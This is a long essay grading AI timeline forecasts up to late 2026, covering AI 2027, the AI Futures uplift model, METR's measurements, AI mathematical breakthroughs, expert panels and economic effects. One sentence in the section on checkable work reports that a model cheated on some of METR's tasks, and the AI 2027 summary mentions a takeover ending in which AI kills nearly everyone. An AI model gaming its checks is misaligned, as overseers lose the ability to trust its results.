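He based his argument on the trend in effective compute, which combines the computation used with improvements in algorithms. Each was adding about half an order of magnitude a year, so effective compute was growing about tenfold a year. Four years of growth had taken models from GPT-2, which he compared to a preschooler, to GPT-4, which he compared to a clever high school student. He expected a similar leap by 2027, helped by "unhobbling", his term for giving models tools and time to think so that they could act as coworkers.

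His projections for the inputs have held up well. Epoch AI's measured rate, 10.7 times a year, is almost exactly the same as his, and investment has exceeded what he projected. He also expected models to outdo many college graduates by 2025 or 2026, which looks about right for written tests of office work. His clearest mistake was expecting open models to fade as American companies guarded their secrets. In mid-2026 the best open models, which are Chinese, were only about three to six months behind the best closed models.

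His main forecast has a year left to come true. Getting the inputs right doesn't settle it, because he relied on the comparison with schoolchildren to get from computation to ability. A model can have more knowledge than any graduate student and still be unable to run a research project, so another leap of the same size may or may not produce a researcher. Cotra's anchors left the same gap between an amount of computation and the ability to do a job.

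### AI 2027

The second document, *AI 2027*, was more detailed. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, published it in April 2025 with Lifland, Scott Alexander and two others. It tells a month-by-month story about an imaginary company called OpenBrain.

In the story, the agents of 2025 are impressive but unreliable. OpenBrain concentrates on models that speed up AI research, and by early 2026 they are automating much of its coding. In March 2027 it has a superhuman coder. Copies of that system speed up the research that produces the next one, and by the end of the year OpenBrain has superintelligence. The story has two endings. In one, the race with China continues and AI kills nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down and people keep control.

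The title of *AI 2027* made the forecast look more confident than it was. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that the story's overall timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By publication, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. The year in the title was the most likely year, which can come well before the median. For example, someone who gives 2027 a 20% chance and spreads the other 80% over later decades can call 2027 the most likely year and still be 80% sure that AGI will come later.

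The story's detail made it easy to grade. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated a pace ratio for each of its numerical predictions for 2025 and concluded that overall progress was running at about 65% of the predicted speed.

The overall figure depends on how you average. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, and the median of all 15 ratios was 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo instead gave each category equal weight, which lowered the result to between 58% and 66%, less favorable to their own forecast. Most of the story's descriptions of 2025 were also accurate, including the unreliable agents and the rapid spread of coding tools. In the story, OpenBrain was three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the real leaders were within about two months of each other.

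In the story, superintelligence arrives about three years after early 2025. At 65% of that pace, it would take 3 ÷ 0.65 = 4.6 years, or until about mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, and estimated mid-2030.

In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead graded the story again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and put the pace at 70% to 90%. Better results account for some of the rise. But the three had also removed some older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, and begun to grade the speedup inside companies separately from the speedup available to the public. So the new grade isn't strictly comparable with the earlier one.

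In its mid-2026 section, "China Wakes Up", *AI 2027* predicted that the Chinese government would merge the country's AI projects and pour resources into computing power, but there was little sign of either. The largest numerical error was about public opinion. Americans had not become more likely to name technology as a leading national problem, as the scenario had predicted they would. So far, *AI 2027* has been more accurate about what the technology can do than about how governments and voters react to it.

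### How the authors' dates moved

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists its authors' median dates for AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental work. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moves both dates about a year and a half earlier.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
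|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

By early 2026, Kokotajlo had moved his forecast about two and a half years later than it had been in April 2025. Several newspapers reported the change as a delay to the end of humanity. Some articles made the delay look larger by comparing his old most likely year with a new median, and some attributed Lifland's figures to him.

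Lifland moved his dates later in 2025, partly because he corrected errors in the *AI 2027* timelines model and partly because METR's trial suggested that AI was slowing programmers down. Three months into 2026, both men moved their dates earlier because coding agents had improved faster than they expected and METR had measured a shorter doubling time on its new tasks. These two forecasters have revised in both directions, whereas the main date in surveys of AI researchers has only moved earlier. Revising in both directions is healthier, but a median that shifts by two years within a year shouldn't inspire much confidence in any particular date.

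The forecasts depend on a nearer milestone, the Automated Coder, which AI reaches when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This is a lower bar than it may seem, because a company could make that choice and still want both. In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

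The AI Futures model originally used METR's time horizon to predict when the Automated Coder would arrive, and the prediction depended mostly on two guesses. One was how long a horizon would be enough. In April Kokotajlo cut his requirement from three years of human work, at 80% success, to one year, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That shortened his forecast by 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his doubling time of four months.

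The other guess is whether the doublings themselves get faster. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about an hour, and a working year is about 2,000 hours, roughly 11 doublings away. At a steady four months each, they take 44 months and end in late 2029. Now suppose each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, as one version of the original *AI 2027* model assumed. Then they take

4 × (1 − 0.9¹¹) ÷ 0.1 ≈ 27 months

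and end in the middle of 2028. Under this assumption even an infinite number of doublings takes only 40 months, so the horizon reaches any length you like by mid-2029. METR found that a plain exponential fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than the accelerating curve it tried, but that can't rule out acceleration later, once AI does much of the research.

### The uplift model

In August 2026 Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead turned to coding uplift as their preferred measure, because they found it easier to guess what uplift an Automated Coder would imply. They also published a simple version of the new model, which has only three inputs. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so the model tracks the gain above 1 and assumes that it doubles at regular intervals. If today's uplift is *U*, the target is *T* and the doubling time is *d* months, the wait is

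d × log₂[(T − 1) ÷ (U − 1)]

Kokotajlo's own estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and a target of 20. That requires log₂(19) = 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. Changing the inputs one at a time shows which of them matter:

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Target | Wait | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 months | May 2028 |
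| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | 33 months | May 2029 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | 44 months | April 2030 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 25 months | September 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | 15 months | November 2027 |
| 2 | 10 months | 20 | 42 months | February 2030 |

The rows that start from 1.2 and 1.04 use METR's follow-up results. They are probably too pessimistic, since the tools in that study were at least six months old by August and METR thinks its figures are low. Changing the estimate of how much AI helps today fivefold, from a gain of 0.2 to a gain of 1, moves the date by only a year. Changing the target within the range the authors consider plausible moves it even less.

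The doubling time is the weak point, because the wait is proportional to it. Kokotajlo took it mainly from surveys in which Anthropic's staff estimated their own uplift, which rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The gain above 1 therefore grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. Allowing for an unusually strong new model raised his estimate to three and a half months, and he then raised it to five because colleagues he respects thought growth was slower.

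Kokotajlo argues that staff may exaggerate, but that this doesn't affect the doubling time unless they exaggerate more over time. That is correct if they inflate the gain by the same factor in every survey. But the programmers in METR's trial reported a gain when AI was slowing them down, an error that isn't proportional to the true effect. Enthusiasm for coding agents also rose sharply over those seven months.

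The full model adds a third method, based on AI companies' revenue. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date for the Automated Coder, and took this as a reason for more confidence. The agreement should add only a little, because he chose the inputs to all three and, according to the update, the authors may have leaned toward their existing views without noticing. Brendan Halstead, by contrast, thought his own version was overconfident, and cut its 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%.

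### November 2026

The largest revision came three months later, on 5 November, when METR reported on its 11-week examination of Anthropic's internal research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the company's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

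Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took these estimates to mean that AI was progressing about 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would. In *AI 2027* the imaginary company reaches that rate five months later. In August Kokotajlo, the boldest of the group, had given an even chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029. The group defines this as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In November all of them expected it to arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows down.

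So the same scenario was behind schedule in August and ahead of schedule in November. Both assessments can be true, because the August grade averaged over benchmarks, revenue, computing power and public opinion, while the November comparison used only how much AI speeds up AI research at one company. If the scenario is right about how the world works, that speedup drives everything that follows, which justifies giving it more weight. But it is much harder to measure than a benchmark score. METR wouldn't be surprised by a true acceleration anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, points out that Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80% estimate from the public version.

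The same report shows that self-reported uplift is a poor input. Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, while the company's progress had only doubled. Researchers also wait for computing power and for experiments to finish, which explains some of the gap. But with 12 as today's value, the simple uplift model predicts an Automated Coder in four months.

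In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the new dates moved in the right direction but too far, and puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. METR's tests from the same month support some caution. To replace the best researchers, an AI must decide what is worth studying, but the public models could not design a single evaluation that METR's staff wanted to use. Anthropic's unreleased models may be better at this, but the doubling METR found with those models was in scores on tasks that are easy to measure.

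## 2026: forecasts overtaken in mathematics and software, while economic effects stay small

In METR's tests of November 2026, models kept getting better at work a computer can check and did poorly at work that needs judgment. The accuracy of the year's forecasts showed a similar split. In mathematics and programming, AI reached milestones earlier than nearly everyone had forecast, in one case by almost three decades. Forecasts of its effect on the economy have mostly held up so far, because most forecasters expected little by now.

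### A date of 2054, reached in 2026

In her December 2024 survey, Grace asked AI researchers when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The median answer was about 2054 (Benjamin Todd, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026). AI solved one in September 2026, 21 months after the survey and in the same month that Grace's team published it. That is a delay factor of 0.06, compared with 0.2 for Go.

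The run of results began on 20 May, when OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. Mathematicians had thought the best known arrangements were close to the limit, but the model produced an infinite family of better ones. The blogger Alberto wrote in *The Month AI Conquered Math* that this was the first prominent open problem central to its field that AI had solved by itself.

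The Millennium problem concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, nobody had known whether a smooth flow could break down. On 8 September OpenAI published a proof that a smooth flow can reach a singularity in a finite time, meaning a point where the equations stop giving finite answers. The paper, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), came with a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A month later OpenAI released results on hundreds more problems in one day. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) count 372 of them and put at least three at the level of a Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics.

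On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and bears on how often prime numbers occur. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* describes a proof of 17 million lines in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. That is probably more Lean than people had ever written. Independent mathematicians ran the proof through several checking programs the next day.

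A count of solved problems is more useful than a few famous results, which could be a lucky streak. In early December, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in the previous six months. That is more than in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the most in any earlier year was four.

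| Who | Forecast | When it happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves a problem of this kind in about 2054 | September 2026 |
| Experts on a forecasting panel, 2025 | 60% chance that AI substantially helps solve a Millennium problem by 2040 | September 2026 |
| Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA | An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050 | November 2026 |
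| Superforecasters | 10% chance that another Millennium problem falls by the end of 2026 | November 2026 |

The last row is the most informative because the superforecasters were asked about "another" problem, so they could already see that one had been solved. Their forecast has a Brier score of 0.81, where lower is better.

### The few who saw it coming

Todd names Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as one of the few people who predicted the progress in mathematics. Schmidt made the forecast in July 2025, and Marcus called it "pure fantasy". In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government to expect AI with the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners by 2027 in most disciplines, including mathematics. That looks about right for mathematics, but it's too early to judge for most of the other disciplines, so it's hard to say whether Anthropic understood something about mathematics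 or just expected rapid progress in everything.

A quarter of the experts on the forecasting panel gave at least an 81% chance that AI would help solve a Millennium problem by 2040, but they may not have expected it soon. Someone who expected it in 2039 could have given the same forecast.

Evidence from just before the breakthroughs seemed to show that they were not close. In January 2026 Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto who follows AI closely, judged the models to be at about the level of contest problems. Alberto considers that view obsolete by May. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that Claude had tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis and failed.

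The hypothesis says that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some trivial ones, lie on a single line. Mathematicians had proved this for at least 41.6% of them, and Claude's failed attempt in August raised the figure to 67.2%. A forecaster who recorded the attempt only as a failure would have missed this progress. Taking it into account might have moved the forecast date much closer, though probably not to November, 102 days later.

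Many informed people's forecasts were far off. Todd, who had put the chance of AI solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027 at 7%, says he expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers, as on the FrontierMath benchmark, and having a new idea. Tao expressed a similar thought in March, when he said mathematicians prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because they think solving it takes a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. It is still unclear whether Alpöge's proof contains either, since nobody can read 17 million lines. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that people soon cut the proof to 300,000 lines, and with more effort to 76,000, and that mathematicians are starting to understand it.

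Only a minority of AI's mathematical results appear to be counterexamples, which refute a conjecture with a single case and may take more searching than insight. They made up 78 of the 372 results (21%) in OpenAI's October release. djbinder found about the same share among AI results on the top 300 problems, and a slightly higher share, a quarter, among human results over the past decade.

### Todd's scorecard

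Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics, but Todd argues that almost everyone underestimated AI progress in general over the 18 months to October 2026. By his account, superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it less, and only the heads of AI companies overestimated it, by a little.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
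| LiveCodeBench Pro score (hard programming problems), end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | *AI 2027*: $38 billion | About $65 billion (Anthropic) |
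| Annualized revenue of the leading AI companies, end of 2026 | Todd: $225 billion | Open, possibly too high |

Todd is grading his own forecasts. In March 2025 he wrote an article arguing that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, which critics dismissed as company hype, so a scorecard that finds everyone too cautious supports his case. Some of the numbers he grades were informal remarks about where the trend led, and he decides which of them count as on track. But his forecasts from August 2025 onward were formal entries in an outside panel, and he includes his 7% forecast on Millennium problems, which was badly wrong. He judges that three of his formal forecasts fell within the ranges he gave and two were far too low. The results themselves aren't in much doubt, but readers can't check whether another person's list of measures would look so lopsided.

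His rule for company leaders is to expect what they predict for six months from now in six to 18 months. Waiting up to three times as long seems like more than "a little". It also matters whether the delay is a fixed length, such as a year, or a multiple of the predicted time. If an executive predicts something in two years, a one-year delay makes it three years, while tripling the wait makes it six. The record of short-range claims can't show which pattern holds, and most of the claims people care about are longer-range.

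Todd traces his early misses to two mistakes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he didn't know whether that would last, so he often put his forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought about benchmark scores in the wrong units. When scores grow by a steady factor, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%.

The second mistake, as with the MATH benchmark, is to extend an S-curve as a straight line. The top score on FrontierMath rose from 2% to 40.7% during 2025. A straight line through those points predicts about 70% for September 2026, while assuming that the odds of success keep growing by the same factor predicts about 91%, close to the actual 94%. This correction helps, but the forecast still depends on which models the forecaster includes. OpenAI's o3 had scored 25.2% in December 2024, and starting from that score, the same method predicts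 only about 54%.

### The LEAP panel

The formal forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025 and plans to run for three years. Each month it surveys about 340 experts (computer scientists, economists, people at AI companies and policy researchers), 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. It repeats some questions later to show whether panelists change their minds, and it collects their reasons as well as their forecasts.

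The programming forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* went out of date fastest. In its survey, which closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The paper reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

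A reader's comment below the post makes this result less dramatic. The set had only 15 problems, so each was worth nearly seven points, and GPT-5.2 had solved five. When the institute asked the question, the four leading models had each solved one problem, covering three different problems in total, so GPT-5.2 added only two that no model had solved before. Luck also matters with so few problems. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average would get five or more out of 15 about one time in twenty. That chance is too small for luck to be a likely explanation of the forecast's error, and the 53% that Todd reports makes it less likely still. But "five years early" makes a difference of a handful of problems sound larger than it is.

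Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, LEAP asked for forecasts of AI's time horizon at the end of the year, defined as the length of software task it could do with 80% success. It was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert said 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3.1 hours.

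The experts' forecast implies a doubling about every seven months, which is close to METR's average since 2019. Growing from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of December takes 1.2 doublings in about eight months.

| Doubling time | Where METR gets it | 80% horizon at the end of 2026, from 1.5 hours in April |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | Models since 2019 | 3.7 hours |
| 131 days | Models since 2023 | 5.8 hours |
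| 89 days | Models since 2024 | 10.9 hours |

The experts used the long-term trend, or something like it, when the recent trend was much faster. That is part of what Todd says he did in early 2025. His own forecast for the end of 2026 was six hours, and in October he thought it was on track.

### What a median of 2050 means

In the same survey, LEAP asked about AGI, defined as a commercial AI system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The institute reported median dates of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters.

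Those dates are conditional. LEAP first asked how likely it was that AGI would exist before 2100, and the median answer was 80%. The year 2050 is the midpoint only if it does. Among experts, the conditional chance was 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 gives an overall chance of 40% by 2050, and the overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional one is 62.5%, at about 2057. (This treats the median answers as if they all came from one person, so it's only a rough guide.)

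The question was also about when most LEAP panelists would *agree* that AGI exists. This avoids an argument over how to test for AGI but adds a delay. People already disagree about whether AGI arrived in 2026, and most of a cautious panel could take years to agree that it exists.

Even so, LEAP's date of 2050 is hard to reconcile with the 2042 that respondents to Grace's survey gave for HLMI, a more demanding milestone that should come later. The gap probably arises because forecasts this distant depend heavily on the question's wording, as they did when Grace asked about tasks and occupations. LEAP's inclusion of economists and policy researchers alongside AI specialists is a less likely cause, since these groups gave nearly the same forecasts in its early surveys.

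In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, LEAP's panelists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The Forecasting Research Institute found that, among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These are modest changes after a year in which benchmark forecasts were mostly too low. Either the panelists think benchmarks are a poor guide to impact, or they haven't yet fully adjusted their forecasts to the benchmark results.

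The respondents also answered before most of AI's mathematical results in 2026. The survey closed nine days before OpenAI announced the unit distance result, so its 2050 estimate does not take those results into account.

### The economy has barely noticed

The milestones AI has overtaken are mostly capabilities, along with revenue, which is a sign of deployment. But AI has so far had little effect on GDP or employment, as Todd and most other forecasters predicted.

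In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, published in November 2026, the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centers had raised US GDP by about 0.3% so far. That seems small for one of the largest peacetime investment booms in American history, but most of the money goes to imports, which don't add to GDP. If a company spends $100 on a data center and $70 of that pays for imported chips, American output rises by $30. Including the effect of the stock market boom brings Furman's estimate to about 0.6%. All of this comes from spending on AI, not from higher productivity, and Furman called the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large".

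AI revenue can beat every forecast and still hardly show in the national economic figures. The $100 billion a year that OpenAI and Anthropic were earning by July is about a third of one percent of a roughly $30 trillion economy. Some of that revenue comes from customers abroad, and some replaces companies' spending on other software.

Forecasts about later years are just as restrained. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. The average economist gave a 61% chance of at least moderate AI progress by 2030, which in the study meant that AI could do almost any five-day freelance programming job. Yet the median forecast in every group was 2.5% annual GDP growth, compared with the 2.0% that government agencies and private forecasters typically expect in the medium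 run. An extra half a point of growth each year would make the economy about 5% larger after ten years than it would otherwise be.

Karger and colleagues then asked people to assume rapid progress, with AI surpassing humans at most cognitive and physical work by 2030 while matching them on cost and reliability. Experts raised their annual growth forecast only to around 4%. At that rate the economy would double in about 18 years, compared with two and a half years in Cotra's definition of transformative AI.

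The deepest disagreement about timelines is probably over what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and more progress in mathematics won't settle it. Karger and colleagues found that this disagreement explained most of the differences between experts' long-run forecasts, while disagreement over how soon such AI would arrive explained less. Published estimates are just as far apart. Karger and colleagues cite an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term. Another estimate gives roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if developers build AI that can broadly replace human labor.

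The economists explained their caution by noting that new technologies have historically spread slowly. Caplan was wrong about GPT-4's exam grade when he reasoned in a similar way, but this reasoning is much better suited to predicting effects than capabilities, and it has worked so far. It would also have worked every year until growth took off, if it ever does, so a few more years of ordinary growth would be only weak evidence against a takeoff.

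### More code, few more programs

An economic effect should appear first in software, since AI is good at programming and programmers have adopted it quickly. A study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which MIT Sloan reported on in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match.

The drop from 180% to 30% is about what you would expect if coding is a minority of the work. Suppose it takes 36% of the effort behind a release, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast, which is what a 180% increase amounts to. Then a release takes

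0.64 + 0.36 ÷ 2.8 = 0.77

of the time it used to, and the same people can make 1 ÷ 0.77 = 1.3 times as many. The 36% is a value chosen to fit, but it isn't far-fetched. The remaining work includes deciding what to build, reviewing the code, and finding out whether users want it.

Download counts are harder for optimists to explain. A release that nobody downloads raises a company's recorded output without benefiting anyone. But download counts leave out programs that companies write for their own use and improvements to existing programs, so the benefit could be larger than the counts indicate.

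### Young workers

Researchers studying employment disagree mostly about causes. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in 2025 that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to others. By their August 2026 update, the gap was 19%. Older workers saw little effect. This pattern is consistent with companies giving beginners' tasks to AI and keeping experienced staff.

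Companies cutting back on junior staff for some other reason would produce the same pattern. Humlum and Vestergaard, whom Karger and colleagues cite, found a similar decline among young workers in Denmark. If AI was the cause, the decline should be strongly linked to whether a person's employer had adopted AI, but it was not. The Banque de France reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring substantially, according to a November report by Head Topics, and youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI.

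The Danish evidence is the strongest reason for doubt because it compares employers directly. Still, a gap that widens from 13% to 19% as AI improves deserves more attention than a one-off dip. People with a year's experience or less made up 15% of new hires at the 15 biggest technology companies in 2023 and about 7% by late 2025. LEAP's median expert expects that share to stay near 7% until 2040. Some panelists blamed AI, and others blamed the wider economy.

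None of this resembles the 10% to 20% unemployment that Amodei warned of in May 2025. He gave a range of one to five years, so the forecast period ends in 2030.

### Why checkable work came first

In mathematics and programming, unlike in most jobs, a computer can check quickly and at almost no cost whether an answer is right. Defector's *What Gets Left Out Of Math's New Era?* makes this point about coding, and argues that how worried you should be about your job depends on how much it relies on "correctness" and how much on judgment.

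Automatic checking helps during training. A developer gives the model a problem, has it write many attempts, and runs each one through a checker. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat the steps that led to passing attempts. Since no person has to mark the attempts, the developer can repeat this millions of times. A person would have to judge each attempt at a business plan, and might not know for years whether the judgment was right.

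It helps again when people use the model. Suppose it has a one in a thousand chance of proving a theorem on each try. In 3,000 independent tries, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

A checker finds the good one out of 3,000. An expert spending an hour on each could need a year and a half of full-time work to find it.

OpenAI's October release shows how well mathematics tolerates failed attempts. The company put about 4,000 open problems to its model and got 372 results, of which 63% were full solutions, so the model completely solved about 6% of the problems. No employer would accept a 94% failure rate from an employee, but in mathematics the failures use up only computing time. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result cost $100 to $1,000. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, the total comes to between about $1,100 and $11,000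 per result, which is cheap for a problem that experts had failed to solve for decades.

A checker has to be hard to fool, or the model may cheat, as GPT-5.6 Sol did on some of METR's tasks. Lean is much harder to fool, but it confirms only that a proof is valid for the statement someone typed in. A person still has to check that this statement is the one mathematicians meant.

Outside mathematics, checking a result often means waiting for real-world evidence. Defector's article on the Riemann proof sorts the sciences by how much they rely on deduction and how much on experiment. AI has also produced many major results in theoretical computer science, which is entirely deductive. In physics the record is mixed. An OpenAI researcher used 400 million tokens looking for a realistic quantum theory of gravity and did not find one. Even a good candidate would have needed an experiment to confirm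 it.

The difficulty of checking work explains much of the gap between AI's capability and its economic effect, but not all of it. Plenty of office work is easy to check, such as matching invoices to payments, and companies have been slow to automate that too. In radiology, rules on payment and liability can delay the use of programs that work. Some of the delay is also the time people take to reorganize, which economists expected.

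Because proofs can be checked, AI's progress in mathematics is also hard to use as evidence about other fields. Understanding AI suggests that the ability to prove the Riemann hypothesis may not extend far beyond abstract fields, so models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. It also raises the possibility that improving AI is itself a mathematical kind of problem, in which case the same skill could speed up AI research. Some of that research can be checked quickly, since a developer can see within hours whether a change lowered a model's loss. It is harder to check a decision about which change is worth a month of a data center's time.

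## How commentators describe AI in late 2026

Commentators in late 2026 disagree most about whether AI will soon automate AI research, as it has automated much of the work of proving theorems. Some expect this within a year or two and think AI will then automate nearly everything else. Others think it is further off, or that it would change the economy slowly even if it happened. Commentators disagree less about what AI can do today.

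### Marcus, Chollet and the missing piece

Gary Marcus still thinks today's systems lack something basic. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) writes that machines make things up, which people can usually avoid, and that they can't match the best human writers. His best argument is that systems have kept making things up through every increase in scale. In *Promises are cheap*, he cites a database of lawyers caught relying on AI fabrications, which grew from 112 cases to 914 in under a year. The new cases show that the problem persists, but not that models are getting worse, because the count would also rise eightfold if eight times as many lawyers used AI.

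Marcus has bet on his view against Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI when the two set out the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*. If a panel of judges decides that AI can do eight of ten listed tasks by then, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

The tasks include following the plot of a new film, learning an unfamiliar video game within hours, and writing legal briefs without invented cases. Three are much harder: writing books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, writing screenplays worthy of an Oscar, and making discoveries worthy of a Nobel. Brundage needs AI to do at least one of those three to win. A reader's comment below the bet objects that any of them would show substantially more ability than AGI requires. If AI did only the other seven tasks, many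 people would call it AGI, but Marcus would still win.

The odds also say more about Brundage than about Marcus. Brundage risks $20,000 to win $2,000, so the bet is worth taking on money alone only if he thinks his chance of winning is above

20,000 ÷ 22,000 ≈ 91%

Marcus's side of the bet breaks even if there is a 9% chance that AI falls short, so even someone who expected AI to do all ten tasks by 2028 could sensibly have taken it.

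On 2 September 2026, Marcus put the number of tasks solved at "approximately zero". That estimate is already hard to defend for the tenth task, converting ordinary written proofs into a form a computer can check. Six days after his statement, OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof with a version in Lean, and in November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis in Lean. The bet requires converting arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature, so the judges could still want more evidence.

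Marcus's earlier forecasts have a mixed record. He was wrong in 2022 that deep learning was hitting a wall, and wrong about mathematics in 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes his forecast that no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks by the end of 2025. By his own count, that forecast held easily. He has also been right to doubt Elon Musk's predicted dates.

François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmark in 2019, gives a more precise account of what is missing. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, rather than how many it already has. Each ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. Most people find the puzzles fairly easy. GPT-4o scored about 5%, but in December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%.

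Chollet called o3 a real breakthrough but not AGI, and predicted that it might score under 30% on the harder version of his benchmark that he was preparing. When that version came out in March 2025, o3 scored only a few percent. He has also said that AGI will have arrived when nobody can invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. This is a better test than a fixed benchmark because developers can't train for puzzles that don't exist yet.

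### Fast capability, slow change

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly. They call AI transformative, but think the speed at which people and organizations change will limit its effects more than its capabilities will.

Kapoor and his coauthors use medicine as their main example. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years. If a drug takes four years to find and six to test, finding it instantly would still leave six years of testing, so the whole process would be only about 1.7 times as fast. They want to know which parts of testing could safely take less time.

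Narayanan and Kapoor had made a similar argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so a normal technology can have large effects. AI's small economic effects over the next eighteen months fit their view, but they also fit the view that AI isn't yet good enough to have large ones.

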